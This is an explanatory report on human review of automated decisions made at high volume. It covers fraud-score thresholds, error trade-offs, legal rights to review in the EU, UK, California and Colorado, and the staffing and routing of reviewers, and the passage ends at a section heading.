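# Human review of automated decisions made by the million: review rights, appeals and sampling audits

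## How automated decisions are made at high volume, and where people can check them

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a transaction that software makes without a person judging the case first. Banks use them to approve card payments, lenders to grant or refuse credit, insurers to settle claims, and online platforms to take down posts. The software may use a trained statistical model or a fixed rule such as "refuse any card past its expiry date", so it need not involve artificial intelligence. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, counts both kinds of decision as automated.

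Most automated decisions pass unnoticed because they give people what they asked for. Problems arise with adverse decisions, which refuse, end, delay or worsen something for the person concerned. Some of these carry a legal right to human review. But a large operator makes far more decisions than its staff could read, so it has to choose which ones they look at and find another way to learn about the rest.

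### One card payment, step by step

A customer in Lyon buys a pair of shoes for €80 from an online shop. The shop's payment processor sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The request carries the amount, the time, a code for the type of shop, and either the card number or a token, which is a substitute number of little use to a thief. Tokens now replace the card number in nearly 60% of Visa's online purchases, according to the company's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

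The software that judges the request adds information the company has on file: how many payments the card has made in the past hour, whether the customer has bought from this shop before, and whether the phone or laptop is familiar. A model trained on past payments, some of which turned out to be fraudulent, combines this information into a score. The scale might run from 0 to 1,000, with high scores for payments that resemble past fraud.

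Somebody at the company sets a threshold for the score. If the threshold is 700, the software approves a payment that scores 640 and declines one that scores 710. Other rules decline a payment whatever its score, for example when the account is empty or the card has expired. Stronger evidence, such as a burst of high-scoring payments within a few minutes, can trigger an account freeze, which blocks every payment until someone lifts it. The shop receives the decision a fraction of a second after submitting the payment, and the customer sees only whether the payment went through.

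A company can also set a middle band of scores in which the software asks the customer for a confirmation code or passes the case to an employee. The company has to design this deliberately. According to EDPS, it is a flawed assumption that automated systems will hand unusual cases to a human. Without an explicit mechanism for deferring, a system will decide a case even when it registers high uncertainty about it.

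### Wrong declines and missed fraud

The model's score is a guess, so the company can wrongly decline a genuine customer's payment or miss fraud and let a thief's payment through. For a given model, the company cannot reduce both errors by moving the threshold, because genuine and fraudulent payments overlap in their scores. The overlap arises because some honest purchases look odd and competent thieves try to make theirs look ordinary.

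In a made-up example of the trade-off between missed fraud and wrong declines, 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. A missed fraud costs the company €100 on average, and a wrong decline costs it €5 in lost fees and annoyed customers.

| Decline at or above | Fraud stopped | Fraud missed | Genuine payments declined | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 40 | 60 | 10 | €6,050 |
| 700 | 70 | 30 | 50 | €3,250 |
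| 500 | 90 | 10 | 900 | €5,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 900 to 700 stops 30 more frauds but causes 40 more wrong declines. Lowering it again to 500 stops another 20 frauds but wrongly declines 850 more genuine customers. Of the three settings, the company would pick 700, where 50 of the 120 declines (42%) affect honest people.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss from missing a fraud and *C* the cost of a wrong decline. Declining is cheaper than approving when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*). With the costs above, the threshold is 5/105, or just under 5%. A company that follows the rule will therefore save money by declining some payments that are about 95% likely to be genuine. The formula leaves out the customer's own loss, such as a missed flight or embarrassment at a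 hotel desk, unless someone at the company adds it to *C*. Setting the threshold is therefore partly a judgement about whose losses matter, and people make it once for millions of cases.

A better model shifts the whole table, stopping more fraud for the same number of wrong declines. It still leaves a threshold to choose.

From here on, a wrong decision means one that a competent reviewer with the full facts would not have made. Declining an honest purchase is therefore wrong, even if it was reasonable given the data available in that fraction of a second. The term describes the result for the person and doesn't imply that anyone was at fault.

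### Volumes in 2026

Visa processed 281.3 billion transactions in its financial year to 30 September 2026, 9% more than the year before, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), *Visa(V.US)Q4营收同比增长13%至121亿美元 跨境支付交易额增长14%*. That averages about 771 million a day, or 8,900 a second. The annual total has grown by about a third since 2023, when it was 212.6 billion, according to Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

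India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money directly between bank accounts, usually by phone, now operates on the same scale. It handled 24.72 billion transactions in November 2026, or 824 million a day, according to operator data reported in Free Press Journal's *Scan, Pay, Repeat! India's UPI Transactions Surge 21% To 24.72 Billion* (2026). IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) puts their total value at 31.13 lakh crore (31.13 trillion) rupees, which works out at roughly 1,260 rupees a payment. So people use the system for small everyday purchases, and no one could afford to have an employee look at each one.

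These are counts of transactions, which only roughly match the number of automated decisions because the shop's processor, the network and the customer's bank may each score the same payment.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file a statement of reasons whenever they restrict a user's content or account, and the European Commission collects these in its *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026 it showed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, about 21 million a day, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. These content moderation figures include only decisions against users and omit the far larger number of posts that platforms checked and left alone, whereas approvals make up nearly all of the payment figures.

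The automated share is much higher at the video platform TikTok. Social Media Today, citing the company's disclosures, reports that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderation staff for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

TikTok is also one of the few operators to publish something like an error rate. For the second half of 2025, it claimed 97.6% precision for its automated enforcement in the EU, according to Social Media Today. If the remaining 2.4% were all wrong removals, about 2.5 million of the roughly 105 million automated removals in those six months were mistakes, or some 13,700 a day. The 97.6% is the company's own figure and covers only content that the software acted on. It does not measure how many harmful videos stayed up, which are the platform's equivalent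 of missed fraud.

Worldwide, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos between October and December 2025, about 0.5% of everything uploaded, and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reinstated videos equal 4.8% of the removals. This does not contradict the earlier TikTok percentage, because the two cover different regions and count different things, and the reinstatements here include videos that people had removed. Each percentage should be reported with a description of the group it covers.

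### The example company

Real operators publish their volumes but very little about their mistakes. The following sections therefore use an invented payment company, called the example company, with a complete set of made-up figures. It makes 2,000 automated decisions a second, or 172.8 million a day, a little over a fifth of the daily traffic of Visa or UPI.

| | Per day | Share that are wrong | Wrong per day |
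|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 172,800,000 | | |
| Declined payments (1 in 100) | 1,728,000 | 5% | 86,400 |
| Account freezes (1 in 10,000) | 17,280 | 10% | 1,728 |

So the company wrongly declines one payment every second, day and night, and wrongly freezes an account every 50 seconds.

The 5% covers declines of every sort. Declines for an empty account are rarely wrong, so the error rate among declines for suspected fraud could be many times higher. In the earlier table's example, 120 of every 1,000 declines rest on suspicion and 50 of those are wrong. The other 880 are all correct, so the overall error rate is 5%.

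Declines and freezes have to be kept as separate groups, partly because they affect people so differently. Someone whose payment is declined can often try again or use another card. Someone whose account is frozen may be unable to pay the rent, and the harm grows each day the freeze lasts. Combining the groups also hides changes in the error rate for freezes. The pooled error rate is 5.05%, almost the rate for declines alone, because there are a hundred declines for every freeze. If the error rate for freezes doubled to 20%, the pooled rate would rise only to 5.15%. A manager watching only that number would see no reason to act, even though another 1,728 people a day were losing access to their money by mistake. Measured against all 172.8 million decisions, wrong declines and wrong freezes together amount to about one in 2,000, which hides how often declines and freezes are wrong.

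These error rates are invented, and a real company would not know its own. Unless it checks, it learns more about the fraud it misses than about the honest payments it declines. When it approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder usually notices and disputes the charge, which gives the company a late and incomplete record of missed fraud. When it declines a payment, the payment never happens, so no later event shows whether it would have been honest. Some customers complain, but others pay with a rival's card and say nothing. Customers protest more over a frozen account than a failed purchase, but the honest ones who give up still look the same in the company's records as fraudsters who leave.

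### Where a person can check

With a human in the loop, a person must judge each case before the decision takes effect. EDPS regards oversight during live operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because an operator can still step in before the output does any harm. This argument is sound where the decision can wait, as with a loan application or a large transfer to an unfamiliar account. Time alone rules out such review for card payments, since the example company declines 20 a second while shoppers stand at the till. Account freezes are a harder case. There is one every five seconds, which a team could conceivably review, but if the suspicion is right, a thief may be emptying the account in the meantime. A company might instead freeze the account first and have an employee check within the hour, which may be a good compromise, although the decision would already have taken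 effect.

The person affected can also ask for a check afterwards, by appealing. Time is less of an obstacle at this stage, and the reviewer can learn things the software didn't know, such as that the customer was on holiday. In two years under the Digital Services Act, platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions on users' content or accounts, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That is around 68,000 a day, which is a lot of corrections but few compared with the 21 million restrictions a day that platforms were filing in 2026. The gap doesn't prove that the remaining decisions were sound, because people appeal only when they know about a decision and think it worth contesting. They may be unaware that software is deciding about them at all, as the EDPS notes, and a thief whose transaction is approved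 has no reason to appeal.

Finally, people can oversee the system as a whole. They choose the model and the threshold, and afterwards they can run a sampling audit, which checks a random sample of decisions to estimate what share of all decisions are wrong. An audit comes too late to spare the customer in Lyon a declined purchase, and nobody will look at her payment unless it is in the sample. But it can give the company an error rate that is missing from its records. Because the sample is random, it includes customers who never complained, and it can include approvals as well as refusals. If the auditors find that one freeze in ten is wrong, the company can move the threshold or repair the model, which changes the outcome for every later customer.

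A check at any stage counts as meaningful human review only if the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the result, and actually assesses the case. The EDPS warns that merely adding a human to the process is unlikely to stop wrongful outcomes. For example, account holders are no better off when an employee clicks "confirm" on a freeze every five seconds.

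## Which decisions carry a legal right to human review

No law in the EU, the UK or the US gives people a right to human review of every automated decision. The right depends on how much of the decision was automated and how much it matters to the person. Each law sets these thresholds differently, so a bank customer whose account is frozen may have a right to human review in London but not in Denver.

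### The EU: Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since May 2018. According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining automated decision-making*, Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions about a person that are based "solely" on automated processing and have a legal or "similarly significant" effect.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a legal effect is a change to someone's rights or contractual status, such as the cancellation of a contract. The regulation doesn't define a "similarly significant" effect, but its preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and recruitment without human intervention. The article still applies if an employee approves every score without thinking.

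A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person has at least the right to:

- obtain human intervention
- express a point of view
- contest the decision.

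A law that authorises an automated decision must provide its own safeguards, but these need not include human review. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of what a law may authorise. A bank that freezes an account because a statute requires it may therefore owe the customer less protection than a bank that does so under its own terms and conditions.

In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company must fit a decision into one of the exceptions before making it. Under the rival reading, people have a right they must invoke, so a company could go ahead until somebody objected.

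### The SCHUFA ruling

Lenders often buy credit scores from another company, which makes it less obvious who made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the company using the score "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo reports. Otherwise, the credit bureau could have owed the applicant nothing because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

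Payment companies also buy scores from card networks and fraud-detection firms. If several banks freeze accounts whenever one supplier flags a customer, that supplier plays much the same role as SCHUFA. But the ruling concerned credit, and it is unsettled how far it extends to fraud scores. The ruling also doesn't specify how often a lender's staff must depart from a score before the lender is no longer drawing strongly on it.

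### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new text would state when companies may make significant decisions solely by automated means, keeping the existing grounds of contract, law and consent. A company could rely on the contract ground even if a person could have made the decision ("regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise").

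At present, a regulator can object that a lender had no need for full automation because its staff could have read the applications. The new wording would remove that objection but keep the right to human intervention. The change would mainly benefit businesses whose staff could handle the volume, such as mortgage lenders. It would matter less to the example company, whose staff could never keep up with its declines.

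The rewrite needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. In mid-October 2026, Rijo still described the original Article 22 as the law in force and wrote that the Commission had "tried to change" the interpretation of the article as a prohibition. The package's amendments to the AI Act had already taken effect in July 2026. Companies should plan on the original Article 22 until an amendment replaces it.

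### The UK: Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. A company may now make most significant decisions by software alone if it provides safeguards, and it no longer needs a contract, a law or consent to justify doing so.

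UK law, much like EU law, gives a right to human review of decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and "no meaningful human involvement". The decision must also involve some evaluation of personal information, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Software that only applies a rule set by people, such as which types of card a shop accepts, isn't making a decision in this sense. So a decline for an expired card probably falls outside the UK articles, although it counts as an automated decision in the wider sense used in this report. A decline for a fraud score above 700 does meet the evaluation requirement, because the score is an evaluation of the customer, even though a person chose the threshold.

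Two restrictions remain. A company cannot use "recognised legitimate interest" as its legal basis for these decisions. This basis covers a list of pre-approved purposes for which a company need not weigh the effect on people. The list includes preventing crime, so a payment company might otherwise have relied on it for its fraud checks. Decisions that use sensitive data also need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority.

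The person has the right to:

- receive information about the decision
- make representations
- obtain human intervention
- contest the decision.

Ministers can specify by regulation which effects count as significant and what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the scope of the right to human review could change without a new Act of Parliament.

### California

Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decisionmaking. The technology does not have to use artificial intelligence, according to *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains replies to public comments from the CPPA, the state's privacy regulator. The regulator narrowed the definition from earlier drafts after Governor Gavin Newsom urged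 caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

The trigger is a "significant decision", one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, work or healthcare. The business must also be large enough for the state's privacy law to cover it. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, it must meet at least one of three thresholds: annual revenue of about $28 million, the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

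The consumer has the right to:

- receive a notice before the business uses the technology
- opt out of it, or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision
- obtain information about how the technology reached its output.

In California, a business can choose whether to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal them, so Californians have no guaranteed right to have a person review a decision already made. For some decisions, the business doesn't have to offer either option. These include certain hiring decisions where the software only assesses ability to do the job and does not unlawfully discriminate.

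The largest gap for payments and lending comes from the privacy law itself, which exempts personal information that companies handle subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on customer privacy at financial institutions. It also exempts data covered by California's own financial privacy act and the federal Farm Credit Act, as well as much of the credit-reporting activity that federal law regulates. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley exemption applies to the data, so a bank isn't exempt as a company. But that act protects people who obtain financial products for personal, family or household purposes, which includes the typical cardholder or loan applicant. Most household lending decisions therefore fall outside the California rules, even though the rules name lending as a covered field.

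### Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on the same day as California's duties and applies to decisions made from then on. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law replaces a broader 2024 law on artificial intelligence that never took effect.

The act applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, healthcare, or essential government services. A right to review arises only after an adverse outcome, such as a denial, a termination or a material reduction in access.

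The act does not count activities relating to technology for fraud prevention, anti-money-laundering controls or sanctions compliance as consequential decisions, an exception that matters greatly to payment companies. The act also excludes content moderation and low-stakes or routine decisions that do not materially influence access to a covered service. Insurers subject to Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms count as compliant.

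After an adverse outcome, the person has the right to:

- receive an explanation of the decision and of the software's part in it
- request the personal data used and correct factual errors
- obtain meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The last phrase could matter a lot at high volume, since a company might argue that reviewing thousands of small decisions costs more than the decisions are worth. The state's Department of Law has adopted rules that specify when companies can decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the act.

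The same rules define "financial or lending service". The August 2026 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), listed extending credit, transmitting or exchanging money, providing deposit or checking accounts, cashing checks, and instalment plans. According to PYMNTS, the adopted definition also expressly includes loan servicing and debt collection, which brings in decisions about existing accounts.

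Colorado does not exempt financial data as California does. Its 2024 law conditionally exempted some federally regulated companies, but the new act dropped those exemptions, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*. Partly for this reason, Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) expected Colorado's rules to shape policy beyond the state. A national lender exempt from California's rules still has to build a review process for its Colorado customers.

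### "Solely", "substantially replace" and "materially influence"

California's phrase is close in practice to the GDPR's "solely", though it sounds looser. A business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the software's output to make a decision without human involvement, according to the definition quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Colorado's threshold is much lower, because software can influence a decision even when a person makes it properly. The table applies the three phrases to a loan application, leaving aside California's exemption for financial data.

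| How the lender refuses the loan | "Solely" (EU and UK) | "Substantially replace" (California) | "Materially influence" (Colorado) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses it and nobody looks | Met | Met | Met |
| An employee confirms the refusal without reading the file | Met | Met | Met |
| An employee studies the file, gives the score real weight and refuses | Not met | Not met | Met |
| An employee refuses after software has only sorted the documents | Not met | Not met | Not met |

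In the third row, a lender can take the decision outside the EU, UK and California rules by employing competent reviewers. In the EU, the SCHUFA judgment complicates this if an outside company produced the score and the employee drew strongly on it.

In Colorado, the argument has been about how to prove that an automated output materially influenced a decision. A revised draft of the rules from October 2026 presumed material influence whenever the output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. A company could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the presumption treats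 correlation as causation. A careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate model, so agreement alone is weak evidence that the output influenced the decision.

That is a fair criticism of using agreement as evidence. But a rejected applicant cannot find out what influenced the reviewer, while the lender can keep a record of it. Putting the burden of proof on the lender is reasonable as long as a good record is enough to rebut the presumption.

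### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes several that affect consumers:

- assessing people's creditworthiness or setting their credit score
- assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance
- deciding eligibility for essential public benefits and services.

The list also includes recruitment, the management of workers, and access to education. Under the entry on creditworthiness, a model that judges whether a customer can repay a loan is high-risk. The entry explicitly excludes AI systems for detecting financial fraud, such as a model that blocks suspicious payments.

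The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using them. It includes no right to have a human reconsider a decision, so someone refused a loan in the EU still has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR for that.

The high-risk duties have not started. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

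### Five decisions compared

In the next table, we assume that software decides alone, the first four customers are private individuals, and the seller is a sole trader. The first four columns show whether each person probably has a right to human review (in California, to an opt-out or an appeal). The last column shows whether the system is high-risk under the AI Act.

| Decision | EU (GDPR) | UK | California | Colorado | High-risk in the EU? |
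|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment declined as suspected fraud | Usually no | Usually no | No | Probably no | No |
| Account frozen as suspected fraud | Probably yes | Probably yes | No | Probably no | No |
| Credit card refused | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Credit limit cut | Probably yes | Probably yes | No | Yes, if material | Yes, if based on creditworthiness |
| Marketplace seller suspended | Probably yes | Probably yes | Unsettled | Probably no | Usually no |

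The refusal of a credit card application is the clearest case of a decision that carries a right to human review. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example, the ICO repeats it, and Colorado's act covers the denial of a lending service. California's rules don't cover these applicants because their data is subject to the federal privacy law.

A declined payment usually has too small an effect for the EU and UK rules to apply, because the customer in Lyon can buy her shoes with another card. A lawyer could argue that refusing a payment order interferes with the customer's contract with her bank, so the refusal might have a legal effect however small the sum. The court did not settle that point in SCHUFA. The rules may also apply in other circumstances, such as when the declined payment was a deposit due that day on a flat.

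In Colorado, the act's fraud exclusion may cover a decline for suspected fraud, but the wording is unclear. The exclusion refers to fraud prevention "including" various controls "required under state or federal law". If the legal requirement limits the whole phrase, the act might still cover a company's voluntary fraud scoring. The broader exclusion seems the more natural reading, since the controls appear as examples of fraud prevention. A decline for another reason would have to pass the test for low-stakes decisions to be excluded.

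Freezing an account has a much larger effect. The ICO says a freeze for suspected fraud "can be" a significant decision because it affects a person's finances. The same reasoning should apply under the GDPR, though a very short freeze might not count as significant, and a freeze that the law requires may carry different safeguards.

Colorado's Department of Law used the closure of a checking account as an example in its August draft, so the act clearly covers accounts. Whether a customer has a right to review of a freeze therefore depends on the reason for it. A freeze for suspected fraud or money laundering is probably excluded, but a freeze over an unpaid fee could carry the right. This gives companies an incentive to describe a freeze as fraud prevention, and the customer will rarely be able to check the stated reason.

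Cutting a credit limit changes the terms of an existing contract. The EU authorities' 2017 guidelines used a reduced card limit as an example of a significant effect, but a reduction from €10,000 to €9,500 would be hard to call significant. The ICO illustrates the absence of human involvement with a bank whose software decides whether to offer a higher limit, but doesn't state whether the effect is significant. Colorado's wording covers limit cuts more clearly, because its definition of an adverse outcome includes a decision that materially reduces access to a service. It is unsettled how large a cut must be to count as material.

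The suspended seller has the strongest claim in the EU and the UK if the marketplace provides most of the seller's income. Rijo's typical examples include a similar case, in which fraud software deactivated a driver. If the seller trades through a company, however, the company has no rights under data protection law. The EU's Digital Services Act can help in that case, because it also protects business users and requires most online platforms to involve qualified staff in deciding complaints about suspensions.

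In the US, a suspended seller's right to human review depends on who imposes the suspension. Colorado's law covers work decisions only where there is or may be an employer-employee relationship, which a marketplace seller doesn't have. California's rules extend to independent contractors, but someone selling shoes to the public is not obviously working for the marketplace. The seller could have a right to review if a payment company cuts off their ability to take cards, because moving money is a financial service and the exemption for household financial data does not cover a business account.

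### Small decisions that do harm only in numbers

All these rights depend on how a decision affects one person. Most of the example company's 86,400 wrong declines a day are a minor nuisance. Together they may do more harm than its 1,728 wrong freezes, but no regime grants a right to review based on the combined total of small effects across people.

In its draft guidance, the ICO recognises that, at scale, similar decisions can affect some people significantly and others hardly at all. Unless a company is confident that it can tell these people apart, it should apply the safeguards to all the decisions. The example company can't tell from a payment request whether a customer has another card or is stranded at a petrol station, so on a strict reading it would have to offer safeguards for all 1,728,000 declines a day. If one customer in a hundred then asked for human intervention, the company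 would have 17,280 cases a day, as many as all its account freezes. It is uncertain whether the final guidance will require this for card payments. A company could reasonably argue that most declines are too trivial to count, but under the draft guidance it would have to identify the exceptions.

Small decisions can also add up for one person. Suppose a customer has moved abroad and bought a new phone, and the software declines 30 of her purchases in a month. Each decline may not be significant on its own, but together they leave her about as badly off as freezing her account would. A company could therefore avoid the right to review, even unintentionally, by declining every payment while leaving the account formally open. The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in SCHUFA to prevent a gap in protection, which is a good argument for treating the 30 declines as one decision if they stem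 from the same judgement about the customer. But SCHUFA concerned a single credit score, so the question remains open.

The choice of threshold affects the most people, but it isn't a decision about any particular customer. So when a company lowers the threshold and wrongly declines more customers, none of these laws gives those additional customers a right to have the choice of threshold reviewed.

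## How many decisions people can review, and which ones to send them

To work out how many reviewers it needs, a company multiplies the cases per day by the minutes per case and divides by the minutes one reviewer can work in a day. Suppose each reviewer at the example company has six hours (360 minutes) a day for reviewing cases after breaks, meetings and training.

| Cases reviewed | Per day | Minutes each | Reviewers needed |
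|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 172,800,000 | 2 | 960,000 |
| Every declined payment | 1,728,000 | 2 | 9,600 |
| Every account freeze | 17,280 | 20 | 960 |

These are the numbers of people at work on a given day. If each employee works 220 days a year, the company needs to employ about 1,600 people to have 960 at work every day. At €30 per productive hour, reviewing every decision would cost €172.8 million a day, and reviewing only the freezes would cost €172,800 a day, or €10 per freeze.

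The number of reviewers needed rises in proportion to the minutes spent on each case. At 5 minutes per freeze, the company needs 240 reviewers, and at 40 minutes it needs 1,920. A manager with too few staff can therefore always clear the work by allowing less time for each case. With 480 reviewers, the company could still review every freeze for 10 minutes, but that may not leave time to phone the customer. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites evidence from patent offices that when promotions reduced the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less valid on average.

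### Why a fully used team falls behind

A team of 960 can review every freeze only if no one is ever idle, so in practice it falls behind. Cases arrive unevenly, and a reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't save that time for a rush at noon. In the standard model of a queue with one reviewer, the average wait is *t* × *u* / (1 − *u*), where *t* is the average time per case and *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With 20-minute cases, the average waits are as follows.

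| Reviewer busy | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 95% | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| 99% | 33 hours |

A large team copes with random variation much better than a small one, because one reviewer's quiet spell offsets another's rush. Reviewing every freeze keeps 240 people busy at any moment. With 250 on duty, the average wait would be about a minute if freezes always arrived at the same average rate.

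Large teams have more trouble with bursts. Suppose criminals try out a batch of stolen passwords and the number of freezes doubles for an hour. The extra 720 freezes need 240 hours of work. With 250 people on duty, only ten are free to work on the backlog, so the team takes 24 hours to catch up. With 300 on duty, it takes four hours. To keep 300 on duty, the company would need 1,200 reviewers a day instead of 960, and they would be busy only 80% of the time.

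When reviews have a deadline, a backlog can leave many cases unreviewed. In Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, transfers are final within seconds, but a bank may first hold a suspicious one for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated this arrangement with enough alerts to keep about five analysts busy. Any payment that no analyst reached in time went through. A team of six left 2% of alerts unreviewed, a team of five 19%, a team of four 59% and a team of three 77%.

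The timing of shifts mattered as much as the size of the team. 52% of alerts expired when the six analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, compared with 2% when staffing followed the daily pattern of payments. The researchers had to assume how long a review takes, so the exact percentages may not apply to a real bank.

### The argument from scale

In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) argues that human review cannot keep up with automated decisions, because the software's output keeps growing while review "will forever be at a human scale". A company with enough workers to review the decisions faithfully could have them make the decisions instead, and would not need the software. Clyde adds that reviewers can't make up for problems the software fails to identify.

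Hiring more people may only postpone the problem. In Naito's model, review is real only while the number of cases times the time per case stays within the reviewers' available time. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays the shortfall by 2.6 years. At Visa's recent growth of 9% a year, the same formula gives eight years. But Naito has in mind fields such as patent examination, where anyone can submit work and the number of examiners grows slowly. A payment company earns fees on its transactions, so it could hire in proportion to its volume, and its main obstacle is the cost of each review.

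Clyde is right that people can't review everything. With 960,000 reviewers, the example company would employ more people than live in many cities. The claim that enough reviewers would make automation pointless is weaker, because companies also automate for speed, which extra reviewers can't provide.

The usual reply is that only a few decisions need a person. *The Mills Review*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), expects retail finance to automate more routine, easily reversed tasks and to apply stronger controls to actions that are high in value or matter to the customer's outcome. About 99% of the example company's decisions are approvals, most of them routine. Only 0.01% are freezes, and a company of this size could probably afford 1,200 reviewers for them.

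The reply is less convincing for larger groups of decisions. Online merchants manually screen 21% of their orders on average, down from 25% in 2024, according to the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026). The council's members screen 8%. Reviewing even 8% of the example company's decisions would take 76,800 people at two minutes per decision. The survey also found that 52% of senior fraud professionals expected spending on fraud staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years.

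A cautious company would also want evidence that its software is reliable before leaving cases to it, and gathering this evidence takes reviewers' time. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, tested a procedure that automates decisions for a range of scores only when recent checks support it. It automated 84%, 67% and 81% of cases on three datasets. Staff still had to review 24%, 46% and 43% of all cases, because they checked some of the automated decisions as well as handling the rest.

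Human review at this scale works if a company can narrow millions of decisions to a few thousand and choose the right ones. A 2026 review of research, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, also favours selective human oversight, but lists as open questions when to call in a person and which cases should come first.

### Routing by severity and reversibility

The simplest rule is to send people the decisions that could do the most harm and are hardest to undo. Under this rule, the example company would have people review every freeze and leave ordinary declines to the software. It might also have them review some approvals, because an instant transfer to a thief is hard to reverse.

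This rule is robust because it does not depend on how well the model estimates its own chance of error. However, it wastes reviewers' time, because they also see all the severe decisions that are plainly correct. If one freeze in ten is wrong, they spend 200 minutes on freezes for every wrong one they review.

### Routing by the model's uncertainty

A company can save much of that time by sending people only the cases the model is unsure about. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, sets out the common form of this rule. The software acts when its confidence meets a threshold and otherwise defers to a person. Coverage measures the share of cases the software decides itself, and selective risk measures the error rate among those cases.

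Suppose that the example company sends reviewers every freeze for which the model puts the probability of fraud below 90%, and that these are a fifth of all freezes.

| Model's confidence in the freeze | Freezes per day | Error rate | Wrong per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90% (reviewed) | 3,456 | 30% | 1,037 | 192 |
| 90% or above (left to the software) | 13,824 | 5% | 691 | 0 |

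Coverage is 80%, meaning that 80% of freezes stand without human review, and selective risk is 5%, meaning that 5% of those unreviewed freezes are wrong. The company needs 192 reviewers instead of 960, before allowing for spare capacity, and they see 60% of the wrong freezes.

The saving depends on calibration, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the freezes it rates 90% likely to be fraud, about 90% should turn out to be fraud. Two models can be almost equally accurate but differ in how well they identify which of their decisions are doubtful. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents for businesses, compared two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, to reach the same reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If those shares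 applied to the example company's freezes, the second system would need 92 fewer reviewers.

### When the model is confidently wrong

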